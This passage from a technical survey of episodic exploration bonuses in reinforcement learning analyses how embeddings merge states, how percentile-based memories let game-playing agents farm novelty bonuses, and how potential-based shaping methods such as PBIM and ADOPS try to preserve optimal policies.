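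Tam and colleagues tested whether language was responsible for the gain. Using an already trained controllable-state network did not help, so prior training alone did not explain it. They also tested a different bonus, which rewarded the agent when a network failed to predict a scene's caption. When they replaced the captions with arbitrary ones that occurred equally often, the agent still learned to lift objects faster than with RND, but it failed at two harder tasks: putting an object in a particular place and finding a toy in a house. Besides grouping images coarsely, the representation therefore has to group them by differences that matter for the task.

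With the original captions or caption-trained image embeddings, Never Give Up learned the lifting and putting tasks with 50 to 70% better sample efficiency than with controllable states. For finding the toy, the improvement was 18 to 38%. The object-classification network made the agent worse at finding the toy, probably because the network was trained on pictures of single objects and the house is full of objects.

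The pretrained embeddings worked only if the agent stored one every eight steps instead of every step. Tam and colleagues suspect this is related to how smoothly the embeddings change relative to the kernel. Storing them less often also saves time, since the large pretrained model runs only once every eight steps. The models learned from real photographs, so the approach suits realistic scenes better than Atari games.

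They also suggest that language would protect an agent from television static, because a person would describe any pattern as a television with no signal. That seems plausible for static, but ten different programmes would probably get ten different captions, so each could still earn a bonus.

An agent that farms the bonus by changing its view will tend to spin on the spot or circle around objects. One way to measure this is to compare the total bonus it receives for turning a full circle in place with the total it receives for walking the same number of steps down a new street.

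### States that the embedding merges

Captions give many places in City the same description, but coverage still improves. Merging two states is harmful when the agent needs a bonus to get from one to the other.

Many rooms in Pitfall! look alike, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that RND therefore gives the agent little reward for discovering a new one. The episodic bonus has the same weakness in principle, because a state in a new room would earn little if it had exactly the same vector as one from an earlier room. But the agent still explored dozens of rooms per episode, so the resemblance can't have been a serious obstacle for the episodic bonus. Where similar rooms are an obstacle, one remedy is to include the agent's history in the embedding, as DEIR does.

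Inverse dynamics can also merge places that look nothing alike. Suppose an agent in a ring of six rooms, numbered 0 to 5, can step forward, step back or stay. An embedding could assign vector A to rooms 0 and 3, B to rooms 1 and 4, and C to rooms 2 and 5. Stepping forward then always changes the vector from A to B, B to C or C to A, stepping back reverses those changes, and staying leaves the vector the same. Each action can be identified from the vectors before and after it, so the training loss provides no pressure to separate opposite rooms. Once the agent has visited three adjacent rooms, the other three earn no more episodic bonus than revisits would.

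*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) proves more generally that one-step inverse dynamics may merge two observations if no single state leads directly to both. The proof includes an environment with no randomness in which an exploration algorithm that relies on such an embedding never learns to reach one of the states.

Lamb and colleagues observed the same failure on a real robot arm. The arm moved at random for six hours between nine positions in a 3-by-3 grid, with virtual walls between some of them. A television, flashing lights and toy birds were in the background. A one-step inverse model ignored the background but merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicted.

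Their remedy, AC-State, predicts the first action the agent took on its way from one observation to another $k$ steps later, for various values of $k$. In the ring, $k = 2$ is enough to separate opposite rooms. From room 0, the agent can reach room 2 in two steps only if it first steps forward, and room 5 only if it first steps back or stays. Telling rooms 2 and 5 apart therefore helps predict the first action. On the robot arm, AC-State recovered all nine positions.

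AC-State also helped with exploration. In one test, the image showed the agent's own maze next to eight others, in which other agents moved at random. Lamb and colleagues counted the agent's visits to each learned state and sent it to the ones it had rarely visited. It reached all 68 positions within 25,000 steps. With an embedding from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the whole image, it reached only 20 positions.

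Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two gaps in AC-State's guarantee. Let $D$ be the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from any controllable state to any other. Lamb and colleagues had assumed that looking about $D$ steps ahead is enough, but Levine and colleagues give an example with four states and $D = 3$ in which two of the states become distinguishable only four steps ahead. In general, $2D^2 + D$ steps are sufficient (210 for $D = 10$), and some environments need a number that grows with the square of $D$.

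The other gap arises in environments where the states an agent can reach at each step follow a fixed cycle. Suppose an agent on a chessboard has to move to an adjacent square at every step. From any starting square, it can never reach both a black square and a white one in the same number of steps. Training may therefore give a black and a white square the same vector, however many steps ahead it covers.

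Levine and colleagues close this gap by adding a second network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action. If the embedding merges states that lead to different places, this prediction fails, so training has to separate them. They prove that the combined method, ACDF, finds a correct embedding for a large class of environments.

The extra network might also help with a television that the agent operates. Suppose a button switches to one of ten equally likely channels, and the agent presses it as often as it does nothing. If the embedding records the channel, each press adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the prediction loss, because the next channel is unpredictable. Recording the channel also lets the model tell pressing from doing nothing, but this reduces the loss by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ for each of those actions, or 1.4 per press. The total loss is therefore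 lower if the embedding ignores the channel. This is an inference from the formula, and the proof doesn't cover it because the proof assumes that the controllable part of the environment contains no randomness.

The guarantees also don't cover many practical tasks. Lamb and colleagues note that theirs excludes continuous control, robots that handle many objects, and environments with irreversible actions. *Sensorimotor World Models*, which trains a one-step model on continuous states and actions, doesn't claim any of these guarantees for its own method. However, the counterexamples show only what an embedding can discard. Never Give Up doesn't limit the number of distinct vectors, and in Montezuma's Revenge its embedding kept most of the information about rooms even though training didn't require it.

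Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues raised the problem of delayed effects, which differs slightly from these examples. Suppose a lever opens a gate five steps after the agent pulls it. Over a single step, pulling the lever changes nothing, and the gate's opening isn't caused by the agent's latest action. A one-step model therefore can't distinguish the gate from passive noise, and the embedding may drop it. Training a model to look five steps ahead favors keeping the gate in the embedding, because an open gate is evidence that the agent pulled the lever. This follows from the training objective, whereas the robot experiment shows only that looking further ahead prevents merging.

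When an embedding merges distinct states, the bonus disappears while much of the environment is still unexplored. Training a classifier to predict the agent's true position from the embedding will show which places the embedding fails to distinguish.

### A reachability network in unfamiliar scenes

Episodic Curiosity has similar failures because its reachability network has to compare pairs of images that may not resemble its training data. Savinov and colleagues tested this by training the network on one DMLab level and using it on another. They also replaced parts of the network.

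| Reachability network | Coverage, no task reward | Task reward, distant goals |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, trained on the matching level | 475 | 24.7 |
| Trained on mazes with doors | 376 | 16.2 |
| Trained on all 30 levels of a DMLab collection | 348 | 19.3 |
| Trained on a puzzle level with keys and doors | 320 | 18.5 |
| Trained on "Dense 2", a single room | 43 | 0.8 |
| Random embedding, trained comparator | 392 | 16.2 |
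| Trained embedding, no comparator | 48 | 5.8 |
| None (plain PPO) | 191 | 8.6 |

The network transfers reasonably well between similar levels, except when it is trained on "Dense 2". Savinov and colleagues suspect that this level, a single room with fixed wall textures, differs too much from mazes whose textures change every episode.

One possible mechanism depends on the short distances within a single room. Two views 26 steps apart may differ from two views 5 steps apart mostly in how far the agent has turned between them. A network that has learned this rule would classify the views before and after a turn as far apart, and the agent could collect the bonus by spinning. The published scores fit this explanation but don't establish it.

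The version without a comparator, which applies a sigmoid to the dot product of two embeddings, classified 78% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 93% for the full network. That drop ruined exploration, so accuracy that seems acceptable for a classifier may be too low for a useful exploration bonus.

The geometry of dot products probably contributes. Two unrelated vectors have a dot product near 0, which the sigmoid turns into a similarity of about 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the bonus is about zero. A new place earns a clear bonus only if its vector points far away from those in memory, but many vectors can't all point far away from each other. For $N$ vectors of length $r$, the average dot product between different vectors is never below $-r^2/(N-1)$. Embedding the two observations with separate networks removes this constraint, which may be why it restored the full accuracy.

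The random embedding did surprisingly well, given how badly an untrained embedding failed in Random Disco Maze. The difference is that Never Give Up compares vectors with a fixed formula, so any irrelevant detail in them counts towards the distance. A trained comparator can learn which features to disregard. (The mazes were also easier in this respect, because their wall textures change only between episodes.)

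Before using a reachability network in a new environment, a designer should measure its accuracy on pairs of observations recorded there. If the accuracy is low, the network needs training data from that environment, which online training supplies, or at least from a varied set that includes similar scenes.

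## How agents farm the bonus through the memory

An agent could farm the bonus even with a perfect embedding, because what counts as familiar also depends on how the agent stores observations, discards them and combines its comparisons. Fu and colleagues saw this in training, when the corner kept earning a bonus because their agent never stored it. The formulas of Savinov and colleagues imply several other cases, derived here mostly for a perfect reachability network and the DMLab settings. The researchers did not report seeing these cases in their agents.

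### A tenth of the memory

Episodic Curiosity measures an observation's similarity to memory as the 90th percentile of the comparator's values. Suppose the comparator gives 1 for stored observations within reach and 0 for all others. In a full memory of 200 entries, the percentile is at or near 0 when up to 20 entries are within reach, and 1 when 21 or more are. A place therefore becomes familiar only when more than a tenth of the memory is within reach of it.

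Imagine that the agent enters a new place, stops there and starts switching channels. Every view is one step from the last, and a perfect network recognizes this. The agent still earns a bonus and stores the view at each step until 21 entries are within reach. This takes about 22 steps, because a new entry sometimes overwrites one of the nearby ones, and earns about 0.33 in total. Under the maximum rule, the same place would earn one bonus of 0.015. (The television is no special attraction here, since standing still earns just as much.)

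The percentile also removes most of the reward for speed. An agent walking down a new corridor at full speed has five stored views within reach behind it. An agent that moves forward only every third step has at most 17, still too few to make its position familiar. Once the memory is full, both earn 0.015 per step.

The rule is stricter early in the episode. While the memory holds six or fewer entries, a single entry within reach stops the bonus.

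### A loop that keeps paying

If a place must fill more than a tenth of the memory to be familiar, at most nine places that are out of reach of each other can be familiar at once. A larger memory doesn't raise this limit, because each place then needs proportionally more entries. An agent can therefore tour twenty places, stay in each until the bonus runs out, and then start again. With random overwriting, I would expect the agent to collect about 18 of the original 22 bonuses at each place on every later lap, though no experiment reports this.

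 That figure comes from a calculation that ignores the views stored on the way between places.

The same thing happens on a continuous loop. Each point has 11 positions within five steps, counting itself and five on either side. If the agent stores views evenly around a loop of $L$ steps, the share of stored views within reach is $11/L$, which is below a tenth when $L$ is more than 110. The agent then earns the bonus on every lap. A loop of about 110 steps takes about seven seconds of game time, so the agent could run it 16 times in an episode. A trained network may also treat views more than five steps away as near, because it never trains on pairs 6 to 25 steps apart. If it treated views up to 12 steps away as near, the loop would have to be 250 to 300 steps long, which still leaves time for six laps.

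Under the graph definition, a second lap around a circle earns no bonus. Under the percentile, this holds only for short circles. Savinov and Lillicrap's maps show an agent receiving negative rewards as it runs in a circle, which is what the formula gives when the circle is short.

The argument that the television's shows all end up in memory has a similar limit. If the network wrongly treats different pictures as far apart, each channel must fill 21 of the 200 memory entries to become familiar. Three channels need only 63 entries, but ten would need 210, so they can never all be familiar at once, and about half of all presses keep earning a bonus. With thirty channels, nearly every press does. The earlier ceiling of 0.15 per episode for ten channels therefore applies only under the maximum rule, where one copy of a picture in memory is enough to make it familiar.

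The television experiments fit this pattern, since the offline agent's task reward fell as the number of pictures rose. But more pictures may make the network less accurate, which would lower the task reward even without any farming.

### Why not use the closest match?

The maximum rule would stop agents from farming the bonus in these ways. If the agent stores one view every six steps, a memory of 200 views covers 1,200 steps of the idealized corridor. But Savinov and colleagues rejected the rule as too sensitive to the network's mistakes.

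The network is about 93% accurate. If it wrongly judged 7% of distant entries to be near, independently of each other, the chance of no mistake among 200 entries would be about one in two million. If one mistake were enough to make a place look familiar, practically every new place would. With the percentile, there would be 14 mistakes on average and the agent could tolerate 20, so a new place would look familiar only about 4% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, since they probably cluster in places that look alike, but allowing for mistakes on a tenth of the entries is sensible for a network with this error rate.

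Jiang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for ETD. They compared four ways of combining the temporal distances to stored states: the minimum, the 10% quantile, the distance to the tenth-nearest state, and the average distance to the ten nearest. The minimum consistently did best. They explain that a single matching state reduces the bonus to zero, which strongly discourages the agent from revisiting states.

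The 10% quantile of distance is the counterpart of the 90th percentile of similarity, so agents can exploit it in the same ways. The minimum distance has the same weakness as the maximum rule, because one distance that is wrongly close to zero removes the bonus for a new place. The minimum suits MiniGrid, where states can recur exactly, but a network is more likely to make such mistakes with camera images.

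With a fixed rank, such as the tenth-largest value that Savinov and colleagues used for the MuJoCo ant, ten nearby entries make a place familiar however large the memory is, so a memory of 1,000 entries can hold a hundred familiar places. But this rank tolerates only nine entries wrongly judged to be near, and a network that made this mistake 7% of the time would misjudge about 70 of the 1,000. A designer can measure this error rate on pairs of observations known to be far apart, then choose a percentile that tolerates slightly more mistakes.

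### Forgetting

When a full memory of 200 entries is overwritten at random, each entry survives a write with probability 199/200. Half of the original entries are gone after about 138 writes, or nine seconds of game time if the agent stores a view at every step. After 1,000 writes, less than 1% remain. An agent that keeps finding new places could therefore return to its starting point late in the episode and earn the bonus again.

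Savinov and colleagues found that the size of the memory made little difference. In the table below, the second and third columns are calculated from the formulas, and the last two give Savinov and colleagues' results.

| Memory size | Nearby entries needed | Half-life in writes | Coverage without task reward | Task reward with distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 69 | 447 ± 6 | 19.4 ± 1.9 |
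| 200 | 21 | 138 | 475 ± 8 | 24.7 ± 2.2 |
| 350 | 36 | 242 | 459 ± 6 | 23.5 ± 1.4 |
| 500 | 51 | 346 | 452 ± 6 | 23.8 ± 2.0 |

The percentile rule may be the reason. A memory of 500 keeps entries two and a half times as long as a memory of 200, but a place also needs two and a half times as many entries to become familiar. With either size, at most nine separate places can be familiar at once, and a loop of about 110 steps keeps earning the bonus. Or the agents may rarely return to places they left long ago, in which case forgetting would matter little under any rule. Repeating the experiment with a fixed rank would help distinguish these explanations.

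The results also suggest that the agents don't exploit the slack in the percentile rule as much as they could. With a full memory of 500, an agent could move forward on only one step in eight and still earn the full bonus in a new corridor. With a memory of 100, it would have to move at nearly full speed. If the agents had moved as slowly as the bonus allowed, they would have covered much less ground with the larger memory, but the coverage scores are almost the same for both sizes.

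Random overwriting does not affect Never Give Up on Atari, whose memory can hold the whole episode, or E3B, whose matrix adds up every state since the episode began.

### A memory that the policy cannot see

In Episodic Curiosity, the policy's input doesn't include the memory that determines its bonus. This can reduce the bonus the agent earns. For example, suppose the agent passes a junction twice, and each of the junction's two corridors earns a bonus of 1 on the first visit. If the policy's input shows only the junction, the best it can do is choose at random, which earns 1.5 on average. If the input also shows which corridor the agent has already visited, the policy can choose the other one and earn 2 in total.

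Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues argue that if the bonus varies in ways the agent can't predict from its observation and action, the decision problem becomes partially observed, which can make it much harder to solve. They therefore give Never Give Up's policy a recurrent network and the bonus from the previous step as an input. That bonus indicates whether the place the agent just reached was new, but the network still has to learn what to record.

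*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) introduces SOFE, a method that adds to the policy's input whatever the agent uses to compute the bonus. For a count-based bonus, this is the table of visit counts. For E3B, it is the matrix that defines the ellipse, or only its diagonal. The bonus then becomes a fixed function of the policy's input. However, the input becomes much larger, since E3B's full matrix has 512 by 512 entries.

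The researchers tested the count-based version of SOFE in mazes of 32 by 32 cells, with six training runs for each method. Agents generally covered more of the maze when they could see the counts, even though the bonus was the same. In a maze that took 75 coordinated actions to solve, three of the learning algorithms performed almost perfectly, but only with SOFE. One of the three already had a recurrent policy and still benefited from seeing the counts.

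In a test of whether trained agents use the counts, the agents were given a false table that showed every cell except one as visited. They headed for the cell shown as unvisited.

SOFE improved E3B's results in MiniHack's MultiRoom and in Habitat. In ProcGen mazes, E3B reached the goal consistently only when the policy received the matrix as input. The policies in MiniHack and ProcGen were recurrent as well.

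SOFE had mixed results against DeRL, which trains separate policies for exploring and for solving the task. The test was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent has to move right at every step despite a small penalty. On the three largest grids, SOFE with the learning algorithm DQN scored 0.70, 0.65 and 0.42, while the best versions of DeRL scored 0.42, 0.63 and 0.10. With two other learning algorithms, SOFE scored lower than DeRL in six of ten comparisons.

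Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute the gains to the reward no longer changing in ways the policy can't observe. But a table of counts also records where the agent has been, which would help it search even if the bonus were easy to learn. Testing an agent that receives the table but no bonus would help separate the two effects. In E3B, the embedding network also keeps changing during training, so the matrix doesn't capture everything that affects the bonus.

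A similar design could work for Episodic Curiosity. When full, its memory holds 200 vectors of 512 numbers each, less than half as many numbers as E3B's matrix. However, a policy that sees the memory may also become better at farming it. With the percentile rule, it could learn to recognize and return to places that have dropped below a tenth of the memory. It would therefore make sense to fix the aggregation rule before showing the memory to the policy.

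### When the bonus changes the best policy

A policy that sees everything and learns perfectly will maximize the sum of task reward and bonus, so it may not be the best policy for the task. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping would rule this out, but neither E3B nor NovelD has that form.

A potential $\Phi$ gives every state a number, and the agent receives the discounted change in that number:

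$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The discounted sum of these rewards over an episode of $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, because all the other terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the total depends only on where the agent started. A detour or a loop gains nothing, so the best policies for the task stay the best, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

A first-visit bonus comes close to this form. Without discounting, it is the change in a potential equal to the number of places visited so far in the episode. But the potential doesn't return to zero at the end, so the agent keeps the total.

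*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends potentials to quantities like this, which depend on more than the current state. It also introduces PBIM, a method for converting arbitrary bonuses into potential-based form. The agent receives its bonuses as usual, but on the last step PBIM subtracts their total, adjusted for discounting.

The single-coin room from the Agent57 experiments illustrates this. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and lies ten steps away, each new square earns 0.02, and the discount factor is 0.99. Going straight to the coin is worth 1.09, of which 0.91 comes from the coin. Visiting the other 223 squares first is worth 1.89, of which only 0.11 comes from the coin, so the bonus makes the detour the better policy. Taking back the bonus leaves only the coin's value, 0.91 for the direct route and 0.11 for the detour, and going straight to the coin is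 best again.

The guarantee requires that the task consist of episodes that end and that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it. A bonus computed from an episodic memory meets the second condition because it depends only on the past. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the result as protection against reward hacking by an agent that has converged to an optimal policy.

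This does not guarantee that the agent explores or learns quickly. After the conversion, the discounted bonuses add up to zero under every policy. An agent that had learned this perfectly but had not yet found any task reward would have no reason to prefer exploring to watching television. The bonus can guide exploration only while the agent's estimates do not fully account for the later deductions that cancel it.

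The repayment can also be very large. At the end of the long route to the coin, it is about 17 times the coin's value, so an agent that finds the coin this way receives a large penalty for taking it. With the same discount factor, the repayment for a bonus received 1,000 steps before the end is more than 20,000 times the original bonus. The amount depends on everything the agent earned during the episode, so it is also hard to predict for a policy without access to its past bonuses.

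*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM and two alternatives in Montezuma's Revenge. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) can take back each bonus after a fixed delay instead of at the end of the episode. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) shrinks the weight of the bonus to zero during training. None of the three did better than plain RND, and the paper concludes that such methods are unsuitable for long episodes that require a lot of exploration.

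The ADOPS method changes the bonus only where it would alter which action is best. It uses the agent's separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. Suppose the agent would lose 0.03 in task reward but gain 0.5 in bonuses by watching television instead of taking the best action for the task. ADOPS lowers the bonus by slightly more than 0.47, so that watching is no longer the better choice. If the agent would instead lose 0.6, ADOPS leaves the bonus alone.

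This allows the total bonus to differ between policies, and the method doesn't require episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS did better than plain RND. But its proof assumes correct values, and a real agent has only estimates. Those estimates are of little use before the agent has found task reward.

The Montezuma's Revenge experiments also used RND, a lifelong bonus, so they do not show how well these conversions work with E3B, NovelD or Episodic Curiosity. *Never Give Up* addresses the same problem more simply by leaving the bonus unchanged and training one of its policies on the task reward alone.
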